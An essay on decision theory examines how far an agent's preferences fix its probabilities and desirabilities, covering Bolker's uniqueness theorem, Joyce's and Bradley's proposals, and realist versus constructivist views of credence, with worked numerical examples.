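Suppose a job applicant is waiting for a letter. She thinks four letters are equally likely: an offer at a high salary, an offer at an ordinary salary, a rejection that invites her to reapply, and a plain rejection. Their desirabilities are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The news that she has an offer at either salary has a desirability of 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 1, and the news of a rejection has −1. If she came to think that an offer had a 3/4 chance of being at the ordinary salary, the desirability of an offer would drop to 0.75, even though she would value money as much as before.

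The proposition that she will get one of the four letters, which she already takes for granted, has a desirability of 0. Jeffrey gave this value to the tautology T, which is true in every possible world. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Savage suggested the news interpretation to Jeffrey, and zero is the natural value for T because its truth is no news. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, regards the zero as a convention. If the applicant learns that she has been rejected, we can leave the desirability of rejection at −1 or make it the new zero. Schwarz compares this to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

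Nothing in this theory corresponds to Savage's consequences. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these results are. Bolker's axioms assume that we can always divide a proposition further in this way.

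Jeffrey's theory also doesn't need constant acts or Savage's other impossible gambles. Jeffrey's agent combines propositions only with "or", and each proposition keeps its existing probability. Mr. Smith can therefore rank "the operation fails and I win $50" without imagining that his wife survives a fatal operation. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

Two of Bolker's axioms connect preferences with probabilities. The averaging axiom requires that, if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A, it rank "A or B" between them. The impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether A and B are equally probable when they are incompatible and equally welcome. We take some C that is incompatible with both and not equally welcome, and see whether the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Suppose that A and B each have a desirability of 1,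 and that C has a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.2. If A has a probability of 0.2 and B only 0.1, "A or C" has a desirability of 0.5 and "B or C" has a desirability of 1/3. The agent is indifferent only if A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever such C we use. Broome compares the impartiality axiom to Savage's P4 and finds both unsatisfactory, because we can explain their purpose only by assuming the expected-utility rule they are supposed to justify.

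A ranking of news is not always a guide to action. Broome discusses a prisoners' dilemma between self-interested twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nice and 1 if both act nasty. If only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If you are 90 per cent sure that your twin will do what you do, the news that you will act nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the news that you will act nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Most people think you should act nasty anyway, because you get more by doing so whatever your twin does. Broome accepts that this may count against Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but defends it as a theory of value, on the grounds that it would be better for you if you acted nice. On this interpretation, an observer needs to know what an agent would welcome, and may not be able to infer that from its choices.

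The theory also requires the agent to have credences about its own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Isaac Levi thought such credences had no sensible interpretation, and that James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

### The uniqueness theorem

Let V(X) be the product P(X) × des(X). Like probability, V is additive: for incompatible propositions, V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B). Desirability is the ratio V/P. Bolker proved that another probability function P′ and desirability function des′ fit the same ranking exactly when there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that

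P′(X) = P(X) × (c × des(X) + d) and

des′(X) = (a × des(X) + b) / (c × des(X) + d),

under three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0,
- c × des(T) + d = 1, and
- c × des(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X in the ranking.

The formula for des′ is a *fractional linear transformation*. It works because P′ equals cV + dP, and P′ × des′ equals aV + bP. Both are sums of additive functions, so they are additive too, and des′ is still a probability-weighted average. The second condition makes the new probabilities add up to one, and the third keeps them positive. The first preserves the order, because if X and Y have desirabilities x and y,

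des′(X) − des′(Y) = (ad − bc) × (x − y) / ((cx + d)(cy + d)),

which has the same sign as x − y.

If c is zero, d must be one, so the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability can change, as in other theories. For the applicant, we can set a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. The probability of an offer becomes 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4, and its desirability becomes 1 / (3/2) = 2/3. The probability of a rejection becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its desirability becomes −1 / (1/2) = −2.

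| News | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High offer | 1/4 | 1.5 | 7/16 | 6/7 |
| Offer of either kind | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary offer | 1/4 | 0.5 | 5/16 | 2/5 |
| High offer or invitation to reapply | 1/2 | 0.5 | 5/8 | 2/5 |
| Any of the four letters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection with invitation to reapply | 1/4 | −0.5 | 3/16 | −2/3 |
| Rejection of either kind | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
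| Plain rejection | 1/4 | −1.5 | 1/16 | −6 |

Both columns of desirabilities rank the propositions in the same order, with the same two tied, so the applicant's preferences fit both descriptions of her. In the first, she thinks her chances are even and would be as disappointed by a rejection as pleased by an offer. In the second, she is confident of an offer but would take a rejection very badly.

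Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, states the theorem with the zero and unit fixed, so only c is left to choose. In the example, fixing them multiplies the new desirabilities by 3/2, giving 1 for an offer and −3 for a rejection. An offer and T then have the same desirabilities as in the original description, but the probabilities still differ.

New evidence would not help an observer choose between the two descriptions. Suppose the applicant learns that she will not get a plain rejection. The probability of an offer rises to 2/3 in the first description and to 4/5 in the second, but the three remaining letters, and all their combinations, still have the same preference order in both.

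### Limits on the freedom

With ten states, Savage's theory with state-dependent utility leaves nine probability ratios free, while Jeffrey's theory leaves only c free, however many propositions the agent ranks. The multiplier c × des(X) + d depends only on how desirable X is, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions is fixed. Broome points out that if a proposition is exactly as desirable as T, its probability is fixed too. For example, "high offer or plain rejection" has a probability of 1/2 in both descriptions.

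The freedom is smaller because the agent already compares values across states when it ranks propositions about them. In the storm-shutter example, two pairs of payments made damage and no damage equally good for the woman. In Jeffrey's theory these are ties between propositions, such as "damage and $6,000" and "no damage and nothing", and any fractional linear transformation preserves them. Her neighbour, who values money equally in both states, would not have both ties, so the two no longer have the same preferences.

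In Jeffrey's theory, the man with no family, whose death was a null state in Savage's, can rank "I die within the year" as very bad news, even if adding a sum of money to it makes no difference to him. The averaging axiom excludes propositions with zero probability, so his death must have positive probability. We could compare that probability with that of another disaster, incompatible with his death, that he finds equally unwelcome.

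Preferences can also rule out a probability function. If A, B and C are incompatible and equally likely, and the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C", whatever the desirabilities. Suppose instead that their probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 and their desirabilities are 3, 2 and 0. "A or C" then has a desirability of 0.3/0.3 = 1, and "B or C" has 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The agent prefers A to B but "B or C" to "A or C", so no probability function that makes A, B and C equally likely fits its preferences.

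The range of the agent's desirabilities limits how far c can vary. For the applicant they run from −1.5 to 1.5, so 1 + c × des(X) is positive for every letter only if c is between −2/3 and 2/3. The probability of an offer is (1 + c)/2, so it can be anything between 1/6 and 5/6. Suppose she also considers two possibilities of negligible probability, with desirabilities of 10 and −10. Then c must be between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of an offer must be between about 0.45 and 0.55.

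If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero, because any positive c would make the multiplier negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and any negative c would do so for a sufficiently good one. The agent's preferences then determine a single probability function. It is not enough for desirability to be unlimited in one direction, since, as Broome notes, a suitable transformation can always turn such a desirability function into a bounded one.

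Broome and Joyce disagree about whether an agent could reasonably have desirabilities without limits. The objection is the St. Petersburg paradox. A game that yields a prize of utility 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has infinite expected utility, because each prize adds 1 to the sum. Broome replies that setting up such a game means assigning probabilities to prizes at will, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow. Joyce still takes a version of the paradox as a compelling reason for agents never to have unbounded preferences, and so expects that a preference order will normally fit more than one probability function. Broome adds that it is hard to tell from a ranking whether it is unbounded, because some bounded rankings, like all unbounded ones, have no best or worst proposition.

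### Probability and value as a vector

The theorem is easier to see in a diagram that shows each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and its value V as the vertical one. The slope of the arrow, V/P, is the proposition's desirability. The applicant's arrow for an offer ends at (1/2, 1/2), and the one for a rejection ends at (1/2, −1/2). Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows, so these two add to (1, 0), the arrow for T. The sum of two arrows always points between them, as the averaging axiom requires.

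The ranking is the order of the arrows by angle, with the steepest upward arrow first, and it does not depend on where we draw the axes. Stretching the diagram vertically changes the unit of desirability, and raising each arrow's tip in proportion to its probability changes the zero. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities.

Suppose we rotate the arrows 30 degrees clockwise. The arrow for an offer drops from 45 degrees above the horizontal to 15 degrees above it, and the arrow for a rejection drops from 45 degrees below to 75 degrees below. After we rescale the diagram so that the probabilities add up to one, an offer has a probability of about 0.79 and a desirability of 0.27, and a rejection has a probability of about 0.21 and a desirability of −3.73. The order of the arrows has not changed.

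The rotation must keep every arrow to the right of the vertical axis, because an arrow on the left would have a negative probability. The arrow for a plain rejection starts about 56 degrees below the horizontal, so we can rotate clockwise by at most 34 degrees. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, some arrows come as close as we like to pointing straight up and others to pointing straight down, so even the smallest rotation would push some of them over the axis.

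Bolker (1998) describes the same contrast using all the weighted sums of P and V, in notes for a talk in Jeffrey's honour that share the title of Jeffrey's book, *The Logic of Decision*. If the only positive sums are multiples of a single function, the probabilities are unique in what Bolker calls the "classic" way. If two positive sums are not multiples of each other, the probabilities have only the "weird" uniqueness of Jeffrey's theory. Bolker says the impartiality axiom keeps the diagram two-dimensional, and calls the axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

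We might conclude that neither probability nor desirability is more objective than the other. Both would be coordinates for describing a preference ranking, and a probability function would express part of what the agent prefers. The agent's choice of probabilities would still be limited, since a given ranking excludes most of them. The argument also assumes that the agent already has a complete ranking. Someone who knows some facts about the world but has only a vague idea of how to act cannot obtain probabilities from a ranking, and may have to form them before deciding what to prefer.

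### Joyce's ranking of confidence

Under some descriptions that fit an agent's ranking, the agent has strange beliefs. Suppose a man thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, thinks he is equally likely to take his umbrella or leave it, and is sure that the weather and his choice are unrelated. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. Taking the umbrella has a desirability of 1 in rain and 0 in dry weather, while leaving it has a desirability of −3 in rain and 2 in dry weather. On average, taking it has a desirability of 0.5 and leaving it −0.5.

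With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1, the probability that it rains and he takes the umbrella becomes 5/16, and the probability that it rains and he leaves it becomes 1/16. The corresponding probabilities for dry weather are 4/16 and 6/16. The probability of rain is now 5/9 if he takes the umbrella and 1/7 if he leaves it. He still prefers to take it, but these probabilities make taking it a sign of rain, which he does not believe it is.

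Joyce's remedy is to give the agent a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is that they are true. The man is as confident that it will rain and he will take the umbrella as he is that it will rain and he will leave it. The transformed probabilities of these propositions are 1/4 × (1 + c) and 1/4 × (1 − 3c), which are equal only if c is zero. Because the preferences leave just one number open, this comparison determines all the probabilities. In Savage's theory with state-dependent utility, it would have fixed only one ratio of probabilities.

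In general, Joyce relies on a theorem that C. Villegas proved in 1964. The agent's confidence ranking must be complete and transitive, and adding an alternative incompatible with both of two propositions must not change their order. If the ranking is also continuous, and the agent can divide any proposition it does not consider impossible into less likely parts, exactly one probability function represents the ranking. Joyce connects this ranking to the agent's preferences with a principle he calls coherence, which requires the agent to be more confident in X than in Y if every probability function that fits its preferences makes X more likely than Y.

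Joyce argues that we need separate axioms for confidence even if we do not seek unique probabilities. If preferences are bounded, they do not settle which proposition is more likely in some pairs. An agent could then satisfy coherence and every axiom of preference while being more confident in X than in Y and also more confident in not-X than in not-Y, which no probability function allows. Someone who wants to base belief on preference might reply that a rational agent has only the beliefs its preferences force on it. But then the applicant could not think an offer and a rejection equally likely, since her preferences fit any probability of an offer between 1/6 and 5/6. Joyce objects that what people can believe does not depend on how strongly they prefer good things to bad, since even a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can think some events unlikely.

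He also argues that other theories do no better, because they obtain unique probabilities only by assuming that the agent ranks implausible prospects. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce's 1999 book, gives the example of an axiom in Fishburn's theory that requires acts that can offset any good or bad event. One such act would have to make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity.

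The chapter extends Bolker's theorem to agents who rank propositions by both confidence and preference under various suppositions. The axioms imply a unique probability function for each supposition and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Because an agent can suppose that it performs an act without treating the act as evidence, the theorem can also support causal decision theory, which recommends acting nastily towards the twin. Joyce accepts that this approach no longer derives belief from preference, and he considers it a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire.

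### Bradley's conditionals

Richard Bradley still uses preferences as the only evidence but extends them to more propositions. His dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), treats the non-uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of the familiar problem that observed behaviour does not determine what people believe and desire. His solution uses attitudes to conditional information, such as "if the company makes an offer, the salary will be high".

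Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, proves that a rational ranking of ordinary sentences and conditionals by their value as news determines a unique probability function and a desirability function that is unique except for its zero and unit. Ordinary sentences obey Jeffrey's axioms, and conditionals obey Ernest Adams's rule that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A.

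The job applicant's case shows why conditionals help. Suppose she could learn either that if she gets an offer, it will be at the high salary, or that if she is rejected, she will be invited to reapply, and that neither would change her credence in an offer. In the first description, the news about the salary has a desirability of 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.25, and the news about reapplying has a desirability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so she is indifferent between them. In the second description, the desirabilities are 3/4 × 6/7 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/7 and 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (−2/3) = 1/3, so she prefers the news about reapplying. The two descriptions therefore imply different rankings of these conditionals, even though they imply the same ranking of every combination of letters.

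Like Savage's acts, conditionals specify what will happen if a state occurs, without specifying whether it will. Unlike constant acts, they need not combine a state with something impossible in it. In *A unified Bayesian decision theory*, Bradley (2007) uses rankings of both factual and conditional possibilities to state the main claims of Savage, Ramsey and Jeffrey in one framework, and derives their theories as special cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites this work as a way to obtain a result like Savage's without requiring the agent to rank every assignment of consequences to states.

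The method depends on how the agent understands the conditional. If someone tells the applicant that any rejection will come with an invitation to reapply, she may take it as a hint that she will be rejected. Suppose this raises her credence in a rejection from 0.5 to 0.6. The news then has a desirability of only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1, so she would rather hear about the salary. An observer who overlooked the hint would conclude that she already thought a rejection more likely than an offer.

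## What distinguishes a belief from a weight of concern

Joyce and Bradley, like the economists who use precautions or proxy events, look for evidence that singles out one probability function as the agent's own, and they assume that there is one to find. The bets of the woman in the storm example fit both a credence of 0.1, with extra concern about the damage, and her neighbour's credence of 0.25. If only one of these descriptions is true of her, something other than her bets must make it true.

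### Constructivism and realism

*Realism and representations in decision theory* distinguishes constructivists from realists. A *constructivist* holds that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities are a device for describing patterns in them. A *realist* holds that credence is a state of mind that does not reduce to preferences and helps to cause them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, draws a similar contrast between behaviouristic and mentalistic interpretations, and observes that economists typically adopt the former and philosophers the latter.

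To a constructivist, asking whether the woman's credence is really 0.1 or 0.25 is like asking whether water really freezes at 0 degrees or at 32. Robert Nau took this kind of view in his 2001 article "De Finetti Was Right: Probability Does Not Exist". De Finetti had used the slogan to deny that probabilities exist outside people's minds. Nau also denied that any number measures belief alone, free of influence from the value of money. In his view, the betting quotient of 0.25 is what exists, and statisticians, decision analysts and economists can manage with that.

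Realists reply that an agent can be represented as having certain beliefs and desires without actually having them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now thinks that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem uses only his preferences, so it still assigns him his old credences and utilities.

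A constructivist will object that nobody could be in Holmes's condition, because having certain credences just is having certain preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption, and that it fits badly with human psychology. Beliefs are connected with fear, anger, perception and memory as well as with choice, and these can conflict. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. It would be surprising if preference alone, of all these, determined what someone believes.

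This does not prove realism. Meacham and Weisberg favour treating degrees of belief as theoretical notions drawn from everyday talk of confidence, but they think psychologists have serious work to do before we can be sure such notions are viable. More evidence about behaviour may not settle the matter either. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott defends David Lewis's conclusion that an agent's choices and sensory evidence together leave its beliefs and desires underdetermined.

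### Zynda's rescaled beliefs

Concern weights are not the only way to change an agent's credences without changing its preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences that fit expected-utility theory also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule that combines them with utilities. In his example, the degree of belief in an event E is

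b(E) = 9 × p(E) + 1,

which runs from 1 to 10. To value an act, we multiply b(E) by the utility of the consequence in E, subtract that utility once, and add up the results.

For Savage's cook, the degree of belief b that the egg is good becomes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1, and the degree of belief that it is rotten becomes 1.9. Breaking the egg into the bowl has a value of (9.1 × 10 − 10) + (1.9 × 0 − 0) = 81, breaking it into the saucer has a value of 78.3, and throwing it away has a value of 54.9. These values are nine times the expected utilities of 9.0, 8.7 and 6.1, so they rank the three acts in the same order. Yet b is not a probability function, because the degrees of belief for "good" and "rotten" add up to 11, while the degree of belief in a certainty is 10.

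Alan Hájek asked in 2008 why anyone should then treat the probabilistic description as the one that gives the cook's credences. He offered a self-described "flat-footed" reply to those who think the choice is a matter of convention, which was that the thesis that rational credences obey the probability calculus concerns probability functions in the standard sense, and b is not one. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Hájek had already rejected attempts to define credence by bets or preferences and proposed treating it as a primitive concept. They imagined a monk who is indifferent among all things but still believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest. If credence is primitive, the fact that b fits the cook's choices is no reason to think that b describes the cook's credences, and by Meacham and Weisberg's distinction the same is true of p.

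Zynda considered a more modest realism, on which the only real features are those shared by all the functions that fit an agent's preferences. He argued that these functions share only a ranking of events by confidence. But a ranking seems too little. Suppose one person gives three states credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank every event, including combinations of states, in the same order. Yet if money is worth the same to them in every state, only the second will pay 65 cents for a ticket that yields a dollar in the first state.

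Edward Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives a different answer, called *structural realism*. Elliott argues that credences, like lengths, are not numbers. We usually measure length on a scale where the length of a whole is the sum of the lengths of its parts. We could instead assign 10 to a one-metre board, 100 to a two-metre board and 1,000 to a three-metre board, and multiply where we now add. The boards would be the same, though we would have to rewrite every physical law that mentions length. Zynda's function is a rescaling of this kind, and it describes the same cook with the same confidence in the egg.

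Elliott's test for a mere change of scale is whether we can translate the old numbers into the new ones, one at a time. For example, wherever p is 0.9, b is 9.1. The translation must also keep credences and utilities independent, so that any credences can be combined with any utilities, as in expected-utility theory. Moving a concern weight fails the test because a translation can give only one result for each number. To turn the neighbour's numbers in the storm example into the woman's, we would have to translate his utility for a dollar into 3 if the damage occurs and 1 if it does not.

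The table lists six descriptions of the cook. All of them give the three acts the same order.

| Degree of belief that the egg is good | How it combines with utility | Same state of mind as the standard description, for a structural realist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | expected utility | (standard description) |
| 9 (ten times the probability) | expected utility | yes |
| 9.1 (Zynda's function) | subtract each utility once | yes |
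| 7.94 (10 to the power 0.9) | raise to the power of the utility, then multiply | yes |
| 0.8 | an attitude to risk turns 0.8 into 0.9 | no |
| 0.5 | utilities count 1.8 times if good and 0.2 times if rotten | no |

A constructivist regards all six as the same because they describe the same preferences. Elliott's test gives a realist a principled reason to disagree about the last one. But the test does not show which description is true of a given cook, so a realist still needs a way to recognize a belief.

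### Responding to evidence

Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* surveys rules for rational credence, the most familiar of which is *conditionalization*, or updating by Bayes' rule. Watching someone learn does not separate their beliefs from their concern, even if only the beliefs respond to evidence in this way. The storm warning in an earlier example failed to separate them for a reason that applies generally.

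Let L(s) be how likely the evidence would be if s were the true state. After learning the evidence, the agent's credence in s is proportional to p(s) × L(s). If its concern weights stay the same, its choices now depend on the products

p(s) × L(s) × c(s).

Before the evidence arrives, the agent's choices depend on q(s), which is proportional to p(s) × c(s), the credence in state s times its concern weight. Conditioning on the evidence rescales each credence in proportion to L(s), the likelihood of the evidence in s, and leaves the concern weights unchanged. The new products are therefore proportional to q(s) × L(s), which is Bayes' rule applied to q, so q responds to evidence exactly as a credence should.

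For example, some evidence might be three times as likely if the damage is coming as if it is not. This evidence would raise the woman's credence from 0.1 to 0.25 and her betting quotient from 0.25 to 0.5. It would also raise her neighbour's credence from 0.25 to 0.5.

We might look instead for changes that no evidence about storms could explain. Suppose the woman's brother promises to repair any damage for free, so that a dollar is then worth the same to her in both states, and her betting quotient drops from 0.25 to 0.1. His promise gives her no reason to expect fewer storms, so the change must be in her concern. But an observer who thinks her credence is 0.25 can say that the promise reduced the value of a dollar after the damage from 1 to 1/3, which gives a quotient of 0.1 because 0.25 × 1/3 is one ninth of 0.75. The observer can infer that her concern weight fell to a third of its earlier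 value, but not what that value was.

### A coin tossed many times

Concern can imitate even a belief about a repeated process, such as tossing a coin. This holds even though long experience might seem to test such a belief more than a single piece of evidence does, since the results can keep contradicting it.

Suppose a gambler is sure that a coin is fair and that the tosses are independent. After n tosses she will receive her winnings, and she will care about them nine times as much for each head in the series. A series with h heads then has a concern weight of 9^h. All series are equally likely, and their concern weights add up to (9 + 1)^n, or 10^n. Her choices therefore fit the function

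q(series) = 9^h / 10^n = 0.9^h × 0.1^(n − h).

This equals the probability of the series for someone who is sure that the coin lands heads nine times in ten. With two tosses, q is 0.81 for two heads, 0.09 for each series with one head, and 0.01 for two tails.

The gambler and a man who is sure of the bias both learn nothing about the coin from watching it, because each is already certain of its chance of landing heads. After 1,000 tosses and 500 heads, with one toss to go, both will still pay 90 cents for a ticket that yields a dollar if the last toss lands heads. The man expected about 900 heads and the gambler expected about 500, but this difference does not show in their bets.

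The two can also match if the gambler is unsure of the coin's bias, though the rival description becomes much less believable. Suppose she gives equal credence to the coin's being fair and to its landing heads one time in ten. Multiplying the odds of heads by nine turns these into biases of 0.9 and 0.5, so her rival, who cares about every series equally, must divide his credence between those. He must divide it unequally, because each toss multiplies the total weight of the series by 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 for her fair coin and by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 for her other coin. For a series of ten tosses, he must start by favouring a bias of 0.9 over one of 0.5 by (5/1.8)^10, or about 27,000 to one. For twenty tosses, the ratio is about 750 million to one.

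If half the tosses land heads, the gambler becomes confident that the coin is fair, while her rival is too sure of the bias to change his mind. His opinion of the coin also depends on how many times it will be tossed. Most of us would conclude that the gambler's description is the true one. That conclusion relies on a view about which opinions are reasonable, and her choices alone do not support that view.

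### Frequencies and accuracy

A person is *calibrated* if about one in ten of the things they give a credence of 0.1 turn out to be true, about nine in ten of those they give 0.9, and so on. Suppose storms damage one in ten houses like the woman's every year. Her credence of 0.1 fits this record, but her neighbour's credence of 0.25 is too high. If both pay 20 cents each year for a ticket that yields a dollar after damage, both lose ten cents a year on average. He makes a mistake in buying the tickets, because he overestimates the chance of damage. She has no reason to regret buying them, because she gets her dollars when she most needs them.

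An observer could infer her concern weight from the record by assuming that her credence matches the frequency of 0.1. This gives the correct weight of three for her, but it also gives three for her neighbour, which is wrong. The inference is reliable only if the person's beliefs are calibrated, and the beliefs of people who bet on rare disasters may not be.

For a single event, accuracy can be used to test whether a number is a belief or a weight of concern. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Given the woman's credence of 0.1, the expected inaccuracy of 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while that of 0.25 is 0.1 × 0.5625 + 0.9 × 0.0625 = 0.1125. She therefore has no reason to adopt 0.25 as her opinion, however useful it is as a price. Her neighbour's credence is 0.25, which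 gives 0.25 an expected inaccuracy of 0.1875 and 0.1 an expected inaccuracy of 0.21. Each of them expects their own credence to be the most accurate, so an observer has to know what they believe before using this test.

The calculation also gives errors the same weight in both states. If the woman minded inaccuracy three times as much when the damage occurred, the number with the lowest expected penalty would be 0.25. A realist can reply that the purpose of a belief is to be true, and that an error about the damage is no larger because the damage is expensive. This seems right, but it is a claim about what belief is for, and it rules out by assumption the weights the observer was trying to detect.

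Even so, the two factors differ in whether they can be accurate. Whether the storm comes determines how accurate the woman's credence is, but it has no such bearing on her concern weight of three, provided the weight measures only how much she would care. She may misjudge what repairs would cost, but that is a mistaken belief about a consequence.

### Experts and surprise

People defer to experts about what will happen far more readily than about what to want. Suppose the woman trusts a meteorologist completely and adopts the meteorologist's credence of 0.3 in the damage. Her betting odds become 3 × 0.3 to 0.7, a betting quotient of about 0.56. Someone with the same trust who valued money equally in both states would have a quotient of 0.3.

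An observer who knew that she deferred to the meteorologist could therefore recover her concern weight from her bets. An observer who didn't know this could not rule out that she values money equally whether or not the damage occurs and thinks the meteorologist always understates the odds of damage by a factor of three. We can infer an agent's credence from an expert's forecast only if we already know that the agent defers to the expert. A bet on the forecast does not establish this, for the same reason that a bet on the damage does not establish her credence.

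Expectation, in the ordinary sense of the word, is closer to what a realist has in mind. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the man who was sure of a bias of 0.9 should be astonished, and the gambler should not be. If we could observe their surprise, we could tell them apart without asking them to choose anything. Surprise is a better guide here than fear, which may grow both with the chance of a loss and with how much the loss matters. But surprise can also mislead, because a person who dreads a disaster may picture it so often that it seems familiar when it happens, even if they always thought it unlikely.

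### Discounting one's own future

Economists face a version of the same problem when they study saving. Most people give less weight to a benefit in ten years than to the same benefit now. One possible reason is that they may not live to enjoy it. Another is pure impatience, which means caring less about one's own welfare because it comes later. Menahem Yaari analysed the first in a 1965 article on uncertain lifetimes and life insurance, in which the chance of survival multiplies the value of later consumption, much as a discount factor does.

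Let S(t) be the probability that a saver is alive at time t, and D(t) the weight that the saver gives to welfare at that time because of impatience. If x(t) is what the saver would consume then, a plan is worth

Σ S(t) × D(t) × u(x(t)).

A saver's plans depend only on the product of his probability of survival and the weight he gives his future welfare, just as an agent's choices depend only on the product of credence and concern. Suppose one man thinks he has a 72 per cent chance of living another ten years and gives his welfare then the same weight as his welfare now. Another thinks his chance is 90 per cent but gives his welfare in ten years a weight of 0.8. Since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, both will give up at most 72 units of utility now to get 100 in ten years if they are still alive.

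An observer could not tell the two men apart by offering them an annuity, which pays more than ordinary savings but only to those who survive. A fair annuity for people with a 90 per cent chance of survival multiplies the return by 1/0.9, and both men value that return at 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 of what it would be worth now. Offering life insurance could help, since one man thinks his own death nearly three times as likely as the other thinks his. But the observer would first have to know how much each man cares about what his heirs receive.

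Mortality data should distinguish the two men, because only one man's factor is an opinion about mortality. Suppose both see a table showing that 90 per cent of people like them survive the next ten years, and both believe it applies to them. The man who feared an early death raises his factor from 0.72 to 0.9 and should save more. The impatient man already accepted the 90 per cent figure, and the table gives him no reason to care more about himself in ten years, so his factor stays at 0.72. Someone might persuade him that impatience is foolish, but they would need a different kind of argument.

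This is another case of deference, this time to a life table instead of the meteorologist. A man who still has a factor of 0.72 after seeing the table may be impatient, or he may believe he is frailer than the people it describes. We could look for reasons for that belief, such as an illness or parents who died young. If there are none, impatience is the better explanation, but that conclusion now depends on his evidence as well as his choices.

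### What a constructivist can answer

Conditionalization needs no evidence besides choices, but it fails to separate belief from concern. Calibration, expertise and mortality data separate them only if we assume that the agent's beliefs respond properly to frequencies, experts or mortality tables. Surprise and sincere statements require no such assumption, but they are not choices between acts.

A constructivist can therefore insist that only choices count as evidence. The "revealed preference" method does this by requiring every unobservable psychological concept to correspond to observable patterns of choice. Baccelli describes it as the official doctrine of economics and parts of psychology. Under this method, the difference between the gambler and the man who believes the coin is biased doesn't matter, since no bet depends on it. But a theorist who uses the method cannot explain why the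 coin astonishes one of them. The monk who is indifferent to everything also has no pattern of preference for the theorist to describe.

A more liberal constructivist would count surprise and speech as further behaviour. A credence of 0.1 might then be the simplest description of how the woman bets, talks and reacts, without being a separate cause of any of them. Elliott is a realist, but a theorem he proves in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* suits a position between this one and full realism. Like Joyce's approach, it adds a ranking of confidence to the agent's preferences, and under certain conditions exactly one probability function fits both. This function can contain more meaningful information than the confidence ranking. For example, the people with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 in the first state had the same confidence ranking but differed in how much they would pay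 for a ticket.

Realists and liberal constructivists may agree about most actual people. Suppose the woman's surprise, her statements and her answers to experts all fit a credence of 0.25, as her bets do. We would then have no reason to say her credence was 0.1 and the rest was concern. The case is harder when someone's bets suggest one number, their surprise suggests another, and they sincerely report a third. A constructivist can say no single probability describes such a person well. A realist who thinks one of the three numbers must be the credence has to say which, and needs a psychological theory to support the choice.

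## Concern for oneself when there may be several of oneself

In the examples so far, each state contains one person who collects the prize. Philosophers have imagined someone who may have a duplicate, or who may wake several times without remembering the earlier awakenings. She may not know which person she is or which awakening she is in, and may care more about some of these people or awakenings than about others. *Self-locating credence* is degree of belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. *Indexical concern* is a special concern for what happens to "me, now".

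The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga presented in a 2000 article. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but nothing in her room shows which day it is. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

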